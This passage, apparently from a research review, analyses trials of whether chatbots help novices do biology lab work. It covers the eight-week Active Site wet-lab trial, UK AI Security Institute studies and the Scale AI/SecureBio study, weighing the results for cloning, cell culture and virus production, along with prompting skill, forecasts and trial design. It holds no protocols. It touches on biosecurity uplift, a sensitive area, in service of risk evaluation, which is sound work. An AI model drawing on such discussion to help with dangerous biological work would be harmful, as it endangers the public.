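Training is unlikely to explain why Anthropic measured large gains and OpenAI small ones, because OpenAI taught its participants how to prompt GPT-4 and Anthropic gave no such help. Removing the safeguards probably matters more in the comparison with RAND, whose teams lost time to refusals. But OpenAI's experts also met few refusals, and their gains were still small.

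The tools had also improved. People in the Opus 4 trial could use Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and compiles what it finds, while OpenAI had switched off browsing in its GPT-4 study. With such a feature, users no longer have to split a question into searches or paste in the relevant page, so a mediocre prompt may get a better answer than it would have in 2023.

The type of task may also have favoured the model. A participant can copy much of a long plan from a chatbot without fully understanding it, but can't do the same with a laboratory procedure. RAND's teams wrote plans too, so the task alone can't explain the difference. The scoring could explain some of it, because RAND's judges rated whether a whole operation was feasible, while Deloitte's rubric assessed its key steps. When Deloitte updated the rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.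 A change that large from marking alone makes it risky to compare ratios across studies.

The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids most of these problems. Both groups had the same task, time limit and rubric, and Anthropic compared them with the same internet arm. People with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher on average. If the ± figures are standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average), a gap that large would rarely occur by chance in groups of eight to ten. Anthropic doesn't explain how it assigned people to the models, and the early version of Sonnet 4 it used was probably weaker than the released one. Still, this is good evidence that people can get much better results from a better model without any training.

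Anthropic found a similar pattern in late 2025 when PhD-level experts wrote a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a difficult virology task. The ratio of the LLM arm's average score to the internet arm's was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The LLM arm's average score rose from 0.50 with Opus 4 to 0.67 with Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 groups had four days instead of two. Dividing each score by its ratio implies that the internet arm's average also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.34. More than a third of the apparent gain from the newer model may therefore have come from the extra time.

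The stronger model is therefore the best-supported explanation for the contrast, though better tools and different scoring probably contributed. The participants may also have been unusually capable, but Anthropic published too little about them to tell. Other companies had published few results for comparison. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published trials of earlier models.

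### The UK institute's novices

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides some evidence from outside the companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report covers a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval, or range of plausible values, is 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

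The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10 percent of the internet arm wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 percent of the LLM arm did. If half of the internet arm succeeded, it would mean about 82 percent. The institute doesn't report the success rate for either arm or the number of participants, so the practical size of the benefit is unclear.

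It also ran laboratory studies and reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult tasks. People who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This is the most direct statement about user behaviour from any of the small trials, and it fits the idea that some novices get little help because they ask too little.

But it is uncertain whether using the model more helped participants succeed. Someone who gets further into an experiment has more to ask about, and a determined person may ask more and work harder. People in trouble also have more reason to consult the model, which could hide some of the benefit of asking. Researchers could test this by randomly prompting some participants to ask more questions and seeing whether they do better. The institute describes no such test and gives no figures for how much more the successful participants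 used the model.

To test models without participants, the UK AI Security Institute wrote troubleshooting questions with photographs, imitating how a novice would ask for help with problems such as contamination or an instrument reading. In mid-2025, models began to outperform human experts on these questions. So a novice's plain wording need not prevent a good answer if the novice notices the problem and sends a photograph. However, researchers wrote the questions and may have included details that a real beginner would leave out.

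The institute found that heavier users did better. In the eight-week trial, Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor sending more images predicted success at growing cells. The two findings are hard to weigh against each other until the institute publishes more of its behavioural results, which it said it hoped to do.

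## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025: what participants did

The eight-week trial recorded participants' behaviour in much more detail than the small studies before it. Over the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about half of them with chatbots. Software logged what participants typed, searched for and had open on their screens, and they gave their opinions of the tools in surveys. Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial. One of the senior authors says in an essay published by METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year.

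### Eight weeks with little help

Active Site recruited people around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and paid them by the hour. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August, or 156 hours in all, far more than the novices at Los Alamos had.

The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence. The tasks modelled how a virus is made from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers chose low-risk materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

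Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure, work out what the equipment was for, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them safety but gave no technical help. Unlike the novices at Los Alamos, participants who got stuck could only ask the chatbot again or look elsewhere. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, although some tasks opened late or required success at an earlier one.

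The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Participants in the LLM arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and could switch between models or use several together. At the start these included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous exchanges. Refusals therefore probably interfered less than in the OpenAI and RAND studies of 2024, but Hong and colleagues do not report how many there were.

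Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet arm. In a final survey, four people in that arm admitted using an AI tool, two of them only once. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Neither arm could send email, use messaging apps or post on forums, which ruled out the help a real beginner might get from other people.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm they came from. Participants submitted their work under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected it and mixed submissions from different arms together. Most of the criteria were measurements, such as the percentage of cells still alive. Long, fluent chatbot answers may have earned extra marks for their length in OpenAI's study, but they could not do so in this trial.

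### Four hours of chatbot training

Before random assignment, every participant took a four-hour course on using chatbots. Its self-paced exercises and written guides taught them how to write prompts, give a model images and documents, and guard against hallucinations (made-up information in a model's output). Some examples were loosely related to biology, but none came from the trial's own tasks.

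The four-hour course was more preparation than RAND or Anthropic had given, but it was short compared with the 156 hours of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues report no test of what participants learned from it, and they recommend stronger and more frequent training in future trials. The METR essay lists teaching novices to get the best from new models as an unsolved problem.

Both arms took the course, so they started on equal terms, but the trial can't show what effect the course had. That would have required another group that had chatbots but no training.

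### More progress, but no more finishers

| Task | Internet arm (76 people) | LLM arm (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The researchers had preregistered completion of the core sequence as their main outcome. One fewer person completed it in the LLM arm than in the internet arm, a difference that means nothing with so few finishers. The LLM arm led on four of the five tasks, including two of the three core ones, but trailed on the whole sequence because of cloning. Fourteen people in the LLM arm produced virus, but only four of them completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine who produced virus in the internet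 arm. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so cloning must have stopped nearly all of the others.

The LLM arm's clearest advantage was in cell culture. Among all participants, the difference in success rates fell just short of significance (p = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the LLM arm succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet arm (p = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the arms, but the numbers excluded were similar, with 12 from the internet arm and 13 from the LLM arm. The LLM arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. In the liquid-measuring task, the median participant needed five attempts in the LLM arm and eight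 in the internet arm.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that chatbots would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though fewer people in the LLM arm finished it, because the model also draws on tasks where that arm did better. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Chatbots most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

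The researchers also divided the four tasks after liquid measuring into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. The nonprofit's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the count as 16 of 17, with the same exception. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. On a separate partial measure of virus production, which the researchers had chosen in advance, ten people in each arm succeeded. Still, the pattern across steps suggests that chatbots helped people start tasks and get further into them.

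Most forecasters expected more participants to succeed than did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet arm and 27 percent of the LLM arm would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, and overestimated what beginners could do even without a chatbot.

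### Twenty-three prompts a day

The novices in the LLM arm generally kept using chatbots after first trying them. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes in a four-hour session. At that rate, someone who attended 37 sessions, the average, would have sent about 850 prompts.

Participants' use of the models varied widely around the average. Hong and colleagues measured each person's total use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The totals ranged from near zero to 1.4 million, roughly a million English words. The researchers excluded two people who left within 48 hours without opening a model, but some of the remaining low totals may belong to others who left early. If the counts include the models' replies, a high total may reflect long answers more than frequent questions.

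OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7 percent of the tokens, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6 percent and Claude for 25.7 percent. These are totals for the whole arm, so they don't show whether individual participants compared two models' answers to the same question or whether each person settled on a favourite.

The best-known figure from the logs is that 40 percent of the LLM arm never uploaded an image. The course had covered image tools, and a beginner who couldn't describe what was wrong with a dish of cells could have photographed it and asked. The METR essay mentions the figure as a possible example of people being slow to learn how to use AI, but adds that more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps.

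The 40 percent figure is also probably too high. The researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's models and to Gemini, but the exported Claude records did not include files, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude was counted as never having sent one. Participants who left in the first week also had little chance to send any. But Claude accounted for only a quarter of the tokens, so a large minority probably did work from text alone.

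Hong and colleagues publish these figures only for the trial as a whole. Unfortunately, they don't report whether people wrote more or better prompts in August than in June, or whether those who began with text moved on to photographs. A week-by-week count would have been direct evidence on whether poor habits fade with practice, and no earlier trial had followed novices' use of chatbots for so long.

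### YouTube and the chatbots

Participants in the LLM arm made fewer web searches than those in the internet arm and used chatbots more than any single website. So chatbots replaced some searching, as they had in OpenAI's study. But the LLM arm still used video sites frequently, and when the researchers asked at the end which resources had been helpful, both arms named YouTube most often.

The internet arm's answers can't show how YouTube compared with chatbots, because its members had no chatbots to choose. In the LLM arm, YouTube came ahead of each model, but participants had divided their time among three companies' products. If 50 of 75 people had named YouTube, and 30 each had named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, YouTube would have come first even if all 75 had named at least one chatbot. The survey therefore shows that people valued video highly, but not that they found it more useful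 than chatbots taken together.

Participants may also have been right to turn to video. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, and a video can show a beginner how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. A participant who read a chatbot's instructions and then watched the technique on YouTube was using both sensibly, although the chatbot would make up a smaller share of the log.

### Losing faith in the models

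In weeks 2 and 8, the researchers asked participants in both arms about the effect of chatbots on their chances of success, their speed and the number of attempts they would need. The LLM arm estimated how much the models were helping, and the internet arm estimated how much models would have helped. By week 8, the LLM arm's estimates of the benefit had fallen and the internet arm's had risen.

General weariness doesn't seem to account for the fall. The two arms gave similar answers to a standard workload questionnaire, and the average frustration score dropped from 5.1 to 4.1 in the LLM arm and from 5.1 to 4.5 in the internet arm. If anything, participants with chatbots became slightly less frustrated as they lost faith in them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models were failing to meet practical needs.

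Another possibility is that both changes came from the same experience. By August, most people in both arms had failed at most of the tasks. People who failed with a chatbot may well have blamed it, and people who failed without one may have imagined that it would have made the difference. Neither group could judge this well, because participants could not see how the other arm was doing. The LLM arm was somewhat ahead on most tasks even as its members grew less convinced that the models helped.

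### Were these people unfamiliar with chatbots?

Most participants were probably already familiar with chatbots, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the trial's disappointing results for most of them. About 81 percent were undergraduates, and the average age was about 23 in the LLM arm and 24 in the internet arm. Most Americans of that age had already tried ChatGPT, and the share was probably higher among students in Boston, most of them in science and engineering.

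Participants also rated chatbots favorably. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM arm gave them an average of 3.8 for both usefulness and ease of use, and the internet arm gave them 4.0 for usefulness and 3.8 for ease of use. People who found chatbots baffling would have given lower scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one participant in eight rated ease of use below the midpoint of 3.

Hong and colleagues call this a baseline survey, but they ran it at the fifth session, after everyone had taken the four-hour course and the LLM arm had spent several days working with the models. The answers may therefore partly reflect the course or those first days in the laboratory. Participants' earlier experience with chatbots would have been the more direct test. The researchers asked about it and used the answers in their analysis, but they don't publish how much experience people had.

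Finding a chatbot easy to use is not a sign of skill, since someone who accepts every first reply may find it very easy. These participants were probably familiar with chatbots, but nobody tested their skill, so they may or may not have been good at using them.

The participants were novices at laboratory work. The LLM arm averaged 5.0 on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, and 0.6 out of 6 for cell culture alone. But half of the participants came from biological fields, so many had probably encountered the vocabulary in lectures. They also scored about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning whose average is 100. A random group of adults would probably have known less about both chatbots and biology.

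### Choosing the wrong materials

The chat transcripts give the closest view of how participants used the models' answers. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Cloning went worse, since it required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants with chatbots requested their first materials sooner than those without, but made a correct request at about the same rate.

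Even so, choosing materials looked like a minor obstacle in the original analysis. Of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a different count in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many people had requested several items, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt at the task, 27 of the 60 used wrong materials, where the original analysis had counted four. Another four had the right materials but used an unsuitable method.

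| LLM arm, molecular cloning | Original count | Count from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had or used the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

By the new count, about half of the novices who requested materials were following a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Of the 29 whose plan was sound, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Requesting several items at once may have been a sensible hedge by people who were unsure of the answer, but it also made them look better informed than they were. The notebooks are better evidence than the request forms because they record what people used.

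### The four behaviours in the logs

The logs cast the most doubt on the suggestion that participants asked few follow-up questions. The typical participant sent 23 prompts a day, so they were plainly going back to the models. But the published counts don't separate follow-ups from new questions, so those prompts could have been one long attempt to solve a problem or unrelated queries, each dropped after the first reply. The counts also don't rule out that some people asked very little, and the lowest token totals suggest that a few did.

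The evidence of poor prompting is indirect, because Hong and colleagues didn't score the prompts for quality. The closest measure is the missing photographs, which show only that some people left a feature unused. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than those of 2026 did. Wording therefore probably affected the advice people got, but this finding doesn't establish how many participants wrote poor prompts.

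The surveys measured a fall in participants' belief that chatbots were useful in general, but not whether anyone had rejected a particular correct answer. Some loss of trust was reasonable, given how often the models were wrong about cloning. There are hints in the notebooks that participants also trusted the models too much. If they used wrong materials because a model had recommended them, this over-reliance may have done more harm in this task than excessive doubt.

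To tell the two apart, someone would have to mark each of the models' answers as right or wrong and then check what the participant did next. The amount of text makes this hard. If all 75 users had sent prompts at the average rate, the logs would contain more than 60,000 prompts. The METR essay lists searching hundreds of pages of transcripts for wrong advice among the difficulties that future trials must deal with.

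The step counts don't show whether participants dropped a promising approach, because they record where people stopped in each task but not why. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so someone who left cloning to tend their cells would look much like someone who had given up on it. The notebook count has the same limitation, because it uses each person's last attempt before they abandoned the task or ran out of time. Stopping is also a mistake only if the approach was sound. The 27 people with the wrong materials would have done better to give up on the plan and ask the model again.

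## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025: does poor use explain the small effect?

By the summer of 2025, chatbots were outscoring experts on many tests of biological knowledge. Yet novices who could use them in the laboratory completed the core tasks no more often than novices who couldn't. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is that benchmarks overstate how much a chatbot helps untrained people, who can't ask questions or judge answers as well as the experts who write the tests. If this is the main reason, beginners will keep getting modest help until they learn some biology or the models require less skill to use.

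The other explanation is that the trial understated how much the same models could help novices who were better at using them. If so, the 2025 result could go out of date just because people get used to chatbots. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may hold, and they say a key challenge for future trials is to work out how much each contributes.

### Looking for signs of poor use

If poor use held people back, participants who used chatbots heavily should have picked up some skill and succeeded more often. Those who arrived with more chatbot experience should have gained more from access. And when a participant's question got a wrong answer, a well-worded question to the same model should get the right one.

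Hong and colleagues looked at use and experience only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They report odds ratios, where 2 means that the odds of success double with each one-standard-deviation increase in a characteristic.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio, internet arm | Odds ratio, LLM arm | Change in the chatbots' benefit (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier chatbot experience | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) |
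| Earlier biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34–1.36) |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39–2.27) |
| YouTube searches | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.66 (0.27–1.65) |
| Tokens per session | – | 1.39 | – |
| Images uploaded | – | 0.95 | – |

The last column is roughly the LLM arm's odds ratio divided by the internet arm's. A number above 1 would mean that people with more of the characteristic gained more from chatbots.

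Heavier use was weakly associated with success at cell culture, though chance could easily have produced the association (P = 0.34). About 69 percent of the LLM arm succeeded, and with an odds ratio of 1.39, someone one step above average in use would have about a 75 percent chance of success. The 95 percent range for that figure is about 61 to 86 percent, so heavy use could have been anything from mildly harmful to very helpful. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that people who used the models more did not perform better. Sending images made no visible difference (P = 0.82), with a range of about 57 to 77 percent.

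Poor use is a less likely explanation for the result on earlier experience. People who said they had more experience with chatbots did somewhat better than others in the internet arm and somewhat worse in the LLM arm. The difference could be chance (P = 0.12), but even the most favourable value in the range, 1.16, would mean that the benefit of chatbots grew only slightly with experience. Chatbots multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8 overall. At 1.16, that figure would be about 2.1 for someone one step more experienced, and the extra step would raise the person's chance of success with a chatbot from 69 to about 72 percent.

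The trial also doesn't support the explanation that novices gained little because they knew too little biology to judge the answers. If that were the reason, those who knew slightly more biology should have gained more, but the estimate suggests they gained less (0.68). This test is weak too, because the trial recruited only novices, whose experience of biology may have been too similar for a difference to show.

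### What the tests could have missed

The reasoning scores show that an analysis of one arm can easily miss an effect. With both arms combined, each step up in reasoning nearly doubled the odds of success (odds ratio 1.91, P = 0.003). In the LLM arm alone, the estimate was almost the same but not significant (P = 0.075). Token and image counts exist only for the LLM arm, so the analysis might have missed an effect of chatbot skill even if it was as large as the effect of reasoning.

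Some failures probably had little to do with chatbots. Of the 24 people in the LLM arm who failed at cell culture, 11 had missed too many sessions to meet the trial's attendance threshold. Counting them as failures makes any link between how people used chatbots and how well they did harder to detect.

As in the UK institute's laboratory studies, participants who were struggling may have used the chatbots most, which would hide some of the benefit. The token count also wasn't limited to cell culture, so someone who spent a month asking about cloning would count as a heavy user. The analyses of chatbot and YouTube use were the only ones Hong and colleagues added after fixing their statistical plan.

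Self-reported experience is also a poor measure of skill, and the four-hour course may have narrowed the differences between participants. Measurement errors usually pull an odds ratio towards 1, and the missing record of images sent to Claude probably pulled the image result that way too. Such errors don't explain as well why the estimate for experience fell below 1.

Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting expertise than participants had, since heavier use didn't clearly help. That may be right, because a person can send hundreds of bad prompts. But the link between use and success would be just as weak if the models could not have helped more, even with better prompts.

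### What went wrong in cloning

Chatbots seemed to help most with cell culture, so studying that task was unlikely to reveal why the overall result was disappointing. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates, based on pilot simulations, to decide how many people to recruit. Comparing those rates with the results shows where chatbots fell short.

| Task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, actual | LLM arm, assumed | LLM arm, actual |
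|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

In cell culture, the LLM arm's advantage was about 14 percentage points, compared with the 5 the researchers had assumed. Far fewer people than expected succeeded at virus production, but the LLM arm's success rate was about 1.5 times the internet arm's, as the researchers had assumed. Only 23 people succeeded, so the match may be luck. The researchers had expected chatbots to help most in cloning, by 27 points, but the LLM arm came out 3 points behind. If poor use explains the small effect, it must have reduced the chatbots' benefit mostly in cloning.

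*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, interprets the trial as a sign that the remaining barriers are mainly physical. On this view, novices are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, manual dexterity and familiarity with equipment, while chatbots are removing the barriers of knowledge and reasoning faster. This fits the low success rates in both arms, but it fits the differences between tasks less well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet arm managed it without a chatbot or a teacher. Many cloning attempts used the wrong materials and would have failed even with better manual skills.

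Both the participants and the models may have contributed to the requests for wrong materials. Chatbots helped participants make their first requests sooner, but not more accurately. Hong and colleagues describe the models' errors here partly as a difficulty in eliciting accurate answers. However, a wrong answer looks the same in a transcript whether the participant left out something the model needed or the model would have failed however the question was asked. A participant who knew more biology might also have caught the mistake.

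Some evidence supports each cause. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems specialised for biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences, which suggests that the general models of 2025 were themselves limited. But those models also had trouble with low-quality prompts, which probably kept some participants from getting a right answer.

Replaying the logs would help separate the causes. Researchers could take a prompt that led to a wrong answer in 2025, ask a skilled user to rewrite it using only the information the participant had, and then send both versions to the same model several times, since its answers vary. If only the rewritten prompt usually got the right materials, the participant's wording was the problem. If neither did, better prompting of this kind would not have helped. If the model's original answer was right, the participant must have misread or rejected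 it. Cloning suits this test because the staff knew which materials were correct. Hong and colleagues report no replay of this kind.

Rodriguez and colleagues' notebook count would also allow a better analysis of experience and use. Only 12 people in the LLM arm succeeded at cloning, too few to compare subgroups, but 33 had or used the right materials and 27 did not. Researchers could check whether experienced or heavy chatbot users were more often among the 33.

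### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The effect on the core tasks may also have been larger than it looked. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing all three, about 12 percent of the LLM arm would have finished, compared with 7 percent of the internet arm. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting such an effect. If chatbots had tripled the odds, about 17 percent would have finished, and the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting that. They had planned for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference they assumed, which was more than 20 percentage points.

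Active Site's best estimate is that the average novice with chatbots would succeed at between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate of one without them. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots had a very large effect on novices, but the effect could still have been large enough to matter.

The median forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues implied that chatbots would more than double the success rate. Forecasters with strong track records came closest, but their medians also implied a doubling, from 8 to 16 percent. The virologists thought chatbots would raise the rate by only about a third.

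The 95 percent range for the actual ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes all of these expectations. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people with chatbots would finish. They may have been less wrong about how much chatbots help, because part of their error came from underestimating how hard the tasks were for beginners.

Many of them still became less worried. Parry and colleagues had also asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Anyone who attributes the result to poor use has less reason to be reassured, because users can get better at working with chatbots.

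The forecasters didn't expect much improvement. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the LLM arm would finish if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts would be too low if practice and better models were both about to remove large obstacles. But the forecasters had just learned that they had been too optimistic about chatbots and may have overcorrected.

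### Slow learners and repeated trials

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, so a trial can underestimate what a model will do for people outside it. He adds that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He presents this as a hypothesis and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

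The trial's rules give his argument some support. Participants could use the chatbots only during their four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

Someone with a goal of their own could practise every evening for a year. In other respects the trial was easier than real life, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the cloning.

Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, and more often later. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for an eight-week trial, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. Companies would still use benchmarks for each release, and the trials would check whether people were still interpreting the benchmark results correctly. If policymakers need constant evidence, he suggests a "continuous" trial that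 recruits new participants as new models appear. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers.

Repeating the trial wouldn't by itself show whether users had improved, because each new trial would have new models as well as new participants. Giving one group an older model would solve this. Suppose that 2025 chatbots raise success at cell culture by 14 points among the 2025 participants and by 20 points among participants recruited in 2027, while a 2027 model raises it by 35 points among the same recruits. Of the 21-point increase between the trials, 6 points would probably come from the users and 15 from the model.

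### Measuring skill directly

A trial can also measure user proficiency at one point in time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends grouping participants by AI literacy, naming the subgroups in advance and recruiting enough people to compare them. In the eight-week trial, Active Site balanced the arms only by whether participants preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to ensure there was enough laboratory space.

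The difficult part of testing whether skilled users gain more than unskilled ones is recruiting enough people. Researchers must split each arm in two and compare the two gains, which doubles the margin of error. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gain would therefore take four times as many people, or about 600 for a trial like this one. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 2,400.

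Some study designs need fewer participants. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe an Amazon study of written plans with 527 participants. They tried to give each of three groups the same mix of earlier chatbot experience. One group worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as skill. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the extra day could account for some of any improvement. Balancing the groups makes earlier chatbot experience unlikely to distort the comparison, but it doesn't show how much that experience matters.

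Randomly assigning the training would be more informative. Researchers could thoroughly teach half of the LLM arm to use a chatbot at the bench and give the other half no training. If the trained half did better, poor use must have been holding the others back. If it didn't, either the skill was useless or the teaching had failed, and researchers could tell which only by testing what people had learned.

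To take manual skill out of the comparison, *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for an experiment in which a novice designs a procedure with AI and trained people or laboratory robots perform it. The cloning notebooks suggest that having trained staff carry out the participants' plans would have prevented only some of the failures, since only about half of the people who requested materials had a sound plan in their last attempt.

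Computer-based tasks allow a simpler check, because a model can also do them alone. Zhang and colleagues compared novices using models with the models working alone, and concluded that the novices were not getting the best available answers out of the models.

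## The Scale AI and SecureBio study: novices who did worse than the models they consulted

The eight-week trial couldn't show how much of the models' potential help its novices had missed, because a chatbot can't grow cells itself and so had no score to compare with theirs. On computer-based tasks, a model can attempt the same questions as the people who consult it. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a study of such tasks with SecureBio and researchers from the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. In that study, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with chatbots did far better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. But on some tests, the novices with chatbots got many fewer questions right than the best model did on its own.

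### Ten people answered most of the questions

The researchers classed ten of the 57 participants as having no background in science or engineering. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though one was taking a degree in computer science. Over two months, the ten worked through six sets of written questions, including virology troubleshooting problems, practical questions about human pathogens, questions on molecular biology techniques, and LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills. The other 47 participants had studied science or engineering and could program. Most of them did a single long task, either one of three coding problems or a virology design problem that could take up to 13 hours.

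People in the LLM arm could choose from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. They also had Gemini Deep Research, a web research tool.

The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to one of the two arms. The other ten participants alternated, using chatbots for one task and only the internet for the next, so every result on the written tests comes from the same ten people under both conditions. Alternating removes the effect of lasting differences in ability, but it also lets people carry knowledge from one task to the next. A term that a chatbot explained during one task could help with a later task done without it, which would make uplift look smaller than it was.

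Some participants in both groups already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare these participants' scores with the others'. Most people doing the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues mention these conditions as a reason to think that nobody cheated, but the lack of a bonus also gave people less reason to persist with a hard question.

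If the researchers kept to their planned allocation, the ten gave roughly 390 answers, about 39 each, and used chatbots for around half of them. Comparing the first weeks with the last would have shown whether two months of practice improved their use of the models, but Zhang and colleagues report only how scores changed within a task. Participants submitted their best guess every half hour. On most tests, the later guesses of people with chatbots scored higher than their earlier ones, while scores in the internet arm hardly changed. This suggests that people benefited from continuing to work with the chatbots after the first reply.

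### What a factor of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, and *From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the claim as roughly four times. The figure is an odds ratio, like the UK AI Security Institute's 4.7, so it compares the two groups' ratios of right answers to wrong ones. The researchers estimate that chatbots raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, making it about three and a half times as high.

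The odds ratio is fairly close to that figure only because right answers were rare. The 95 percent range for the ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5 percent accuracy, that corresponds to 12 to 27 percent with chatbots, which is a substantial gain even at the low end.

Both percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions, and most of the unadjusted scores are higher. On the pathogen test, accuracy rose about fourfold, from 10.4 percent without chatbots to 41.3 percent with them. On the virology test, it rose more than fivefold, from 5.1 to 27.7 percent.

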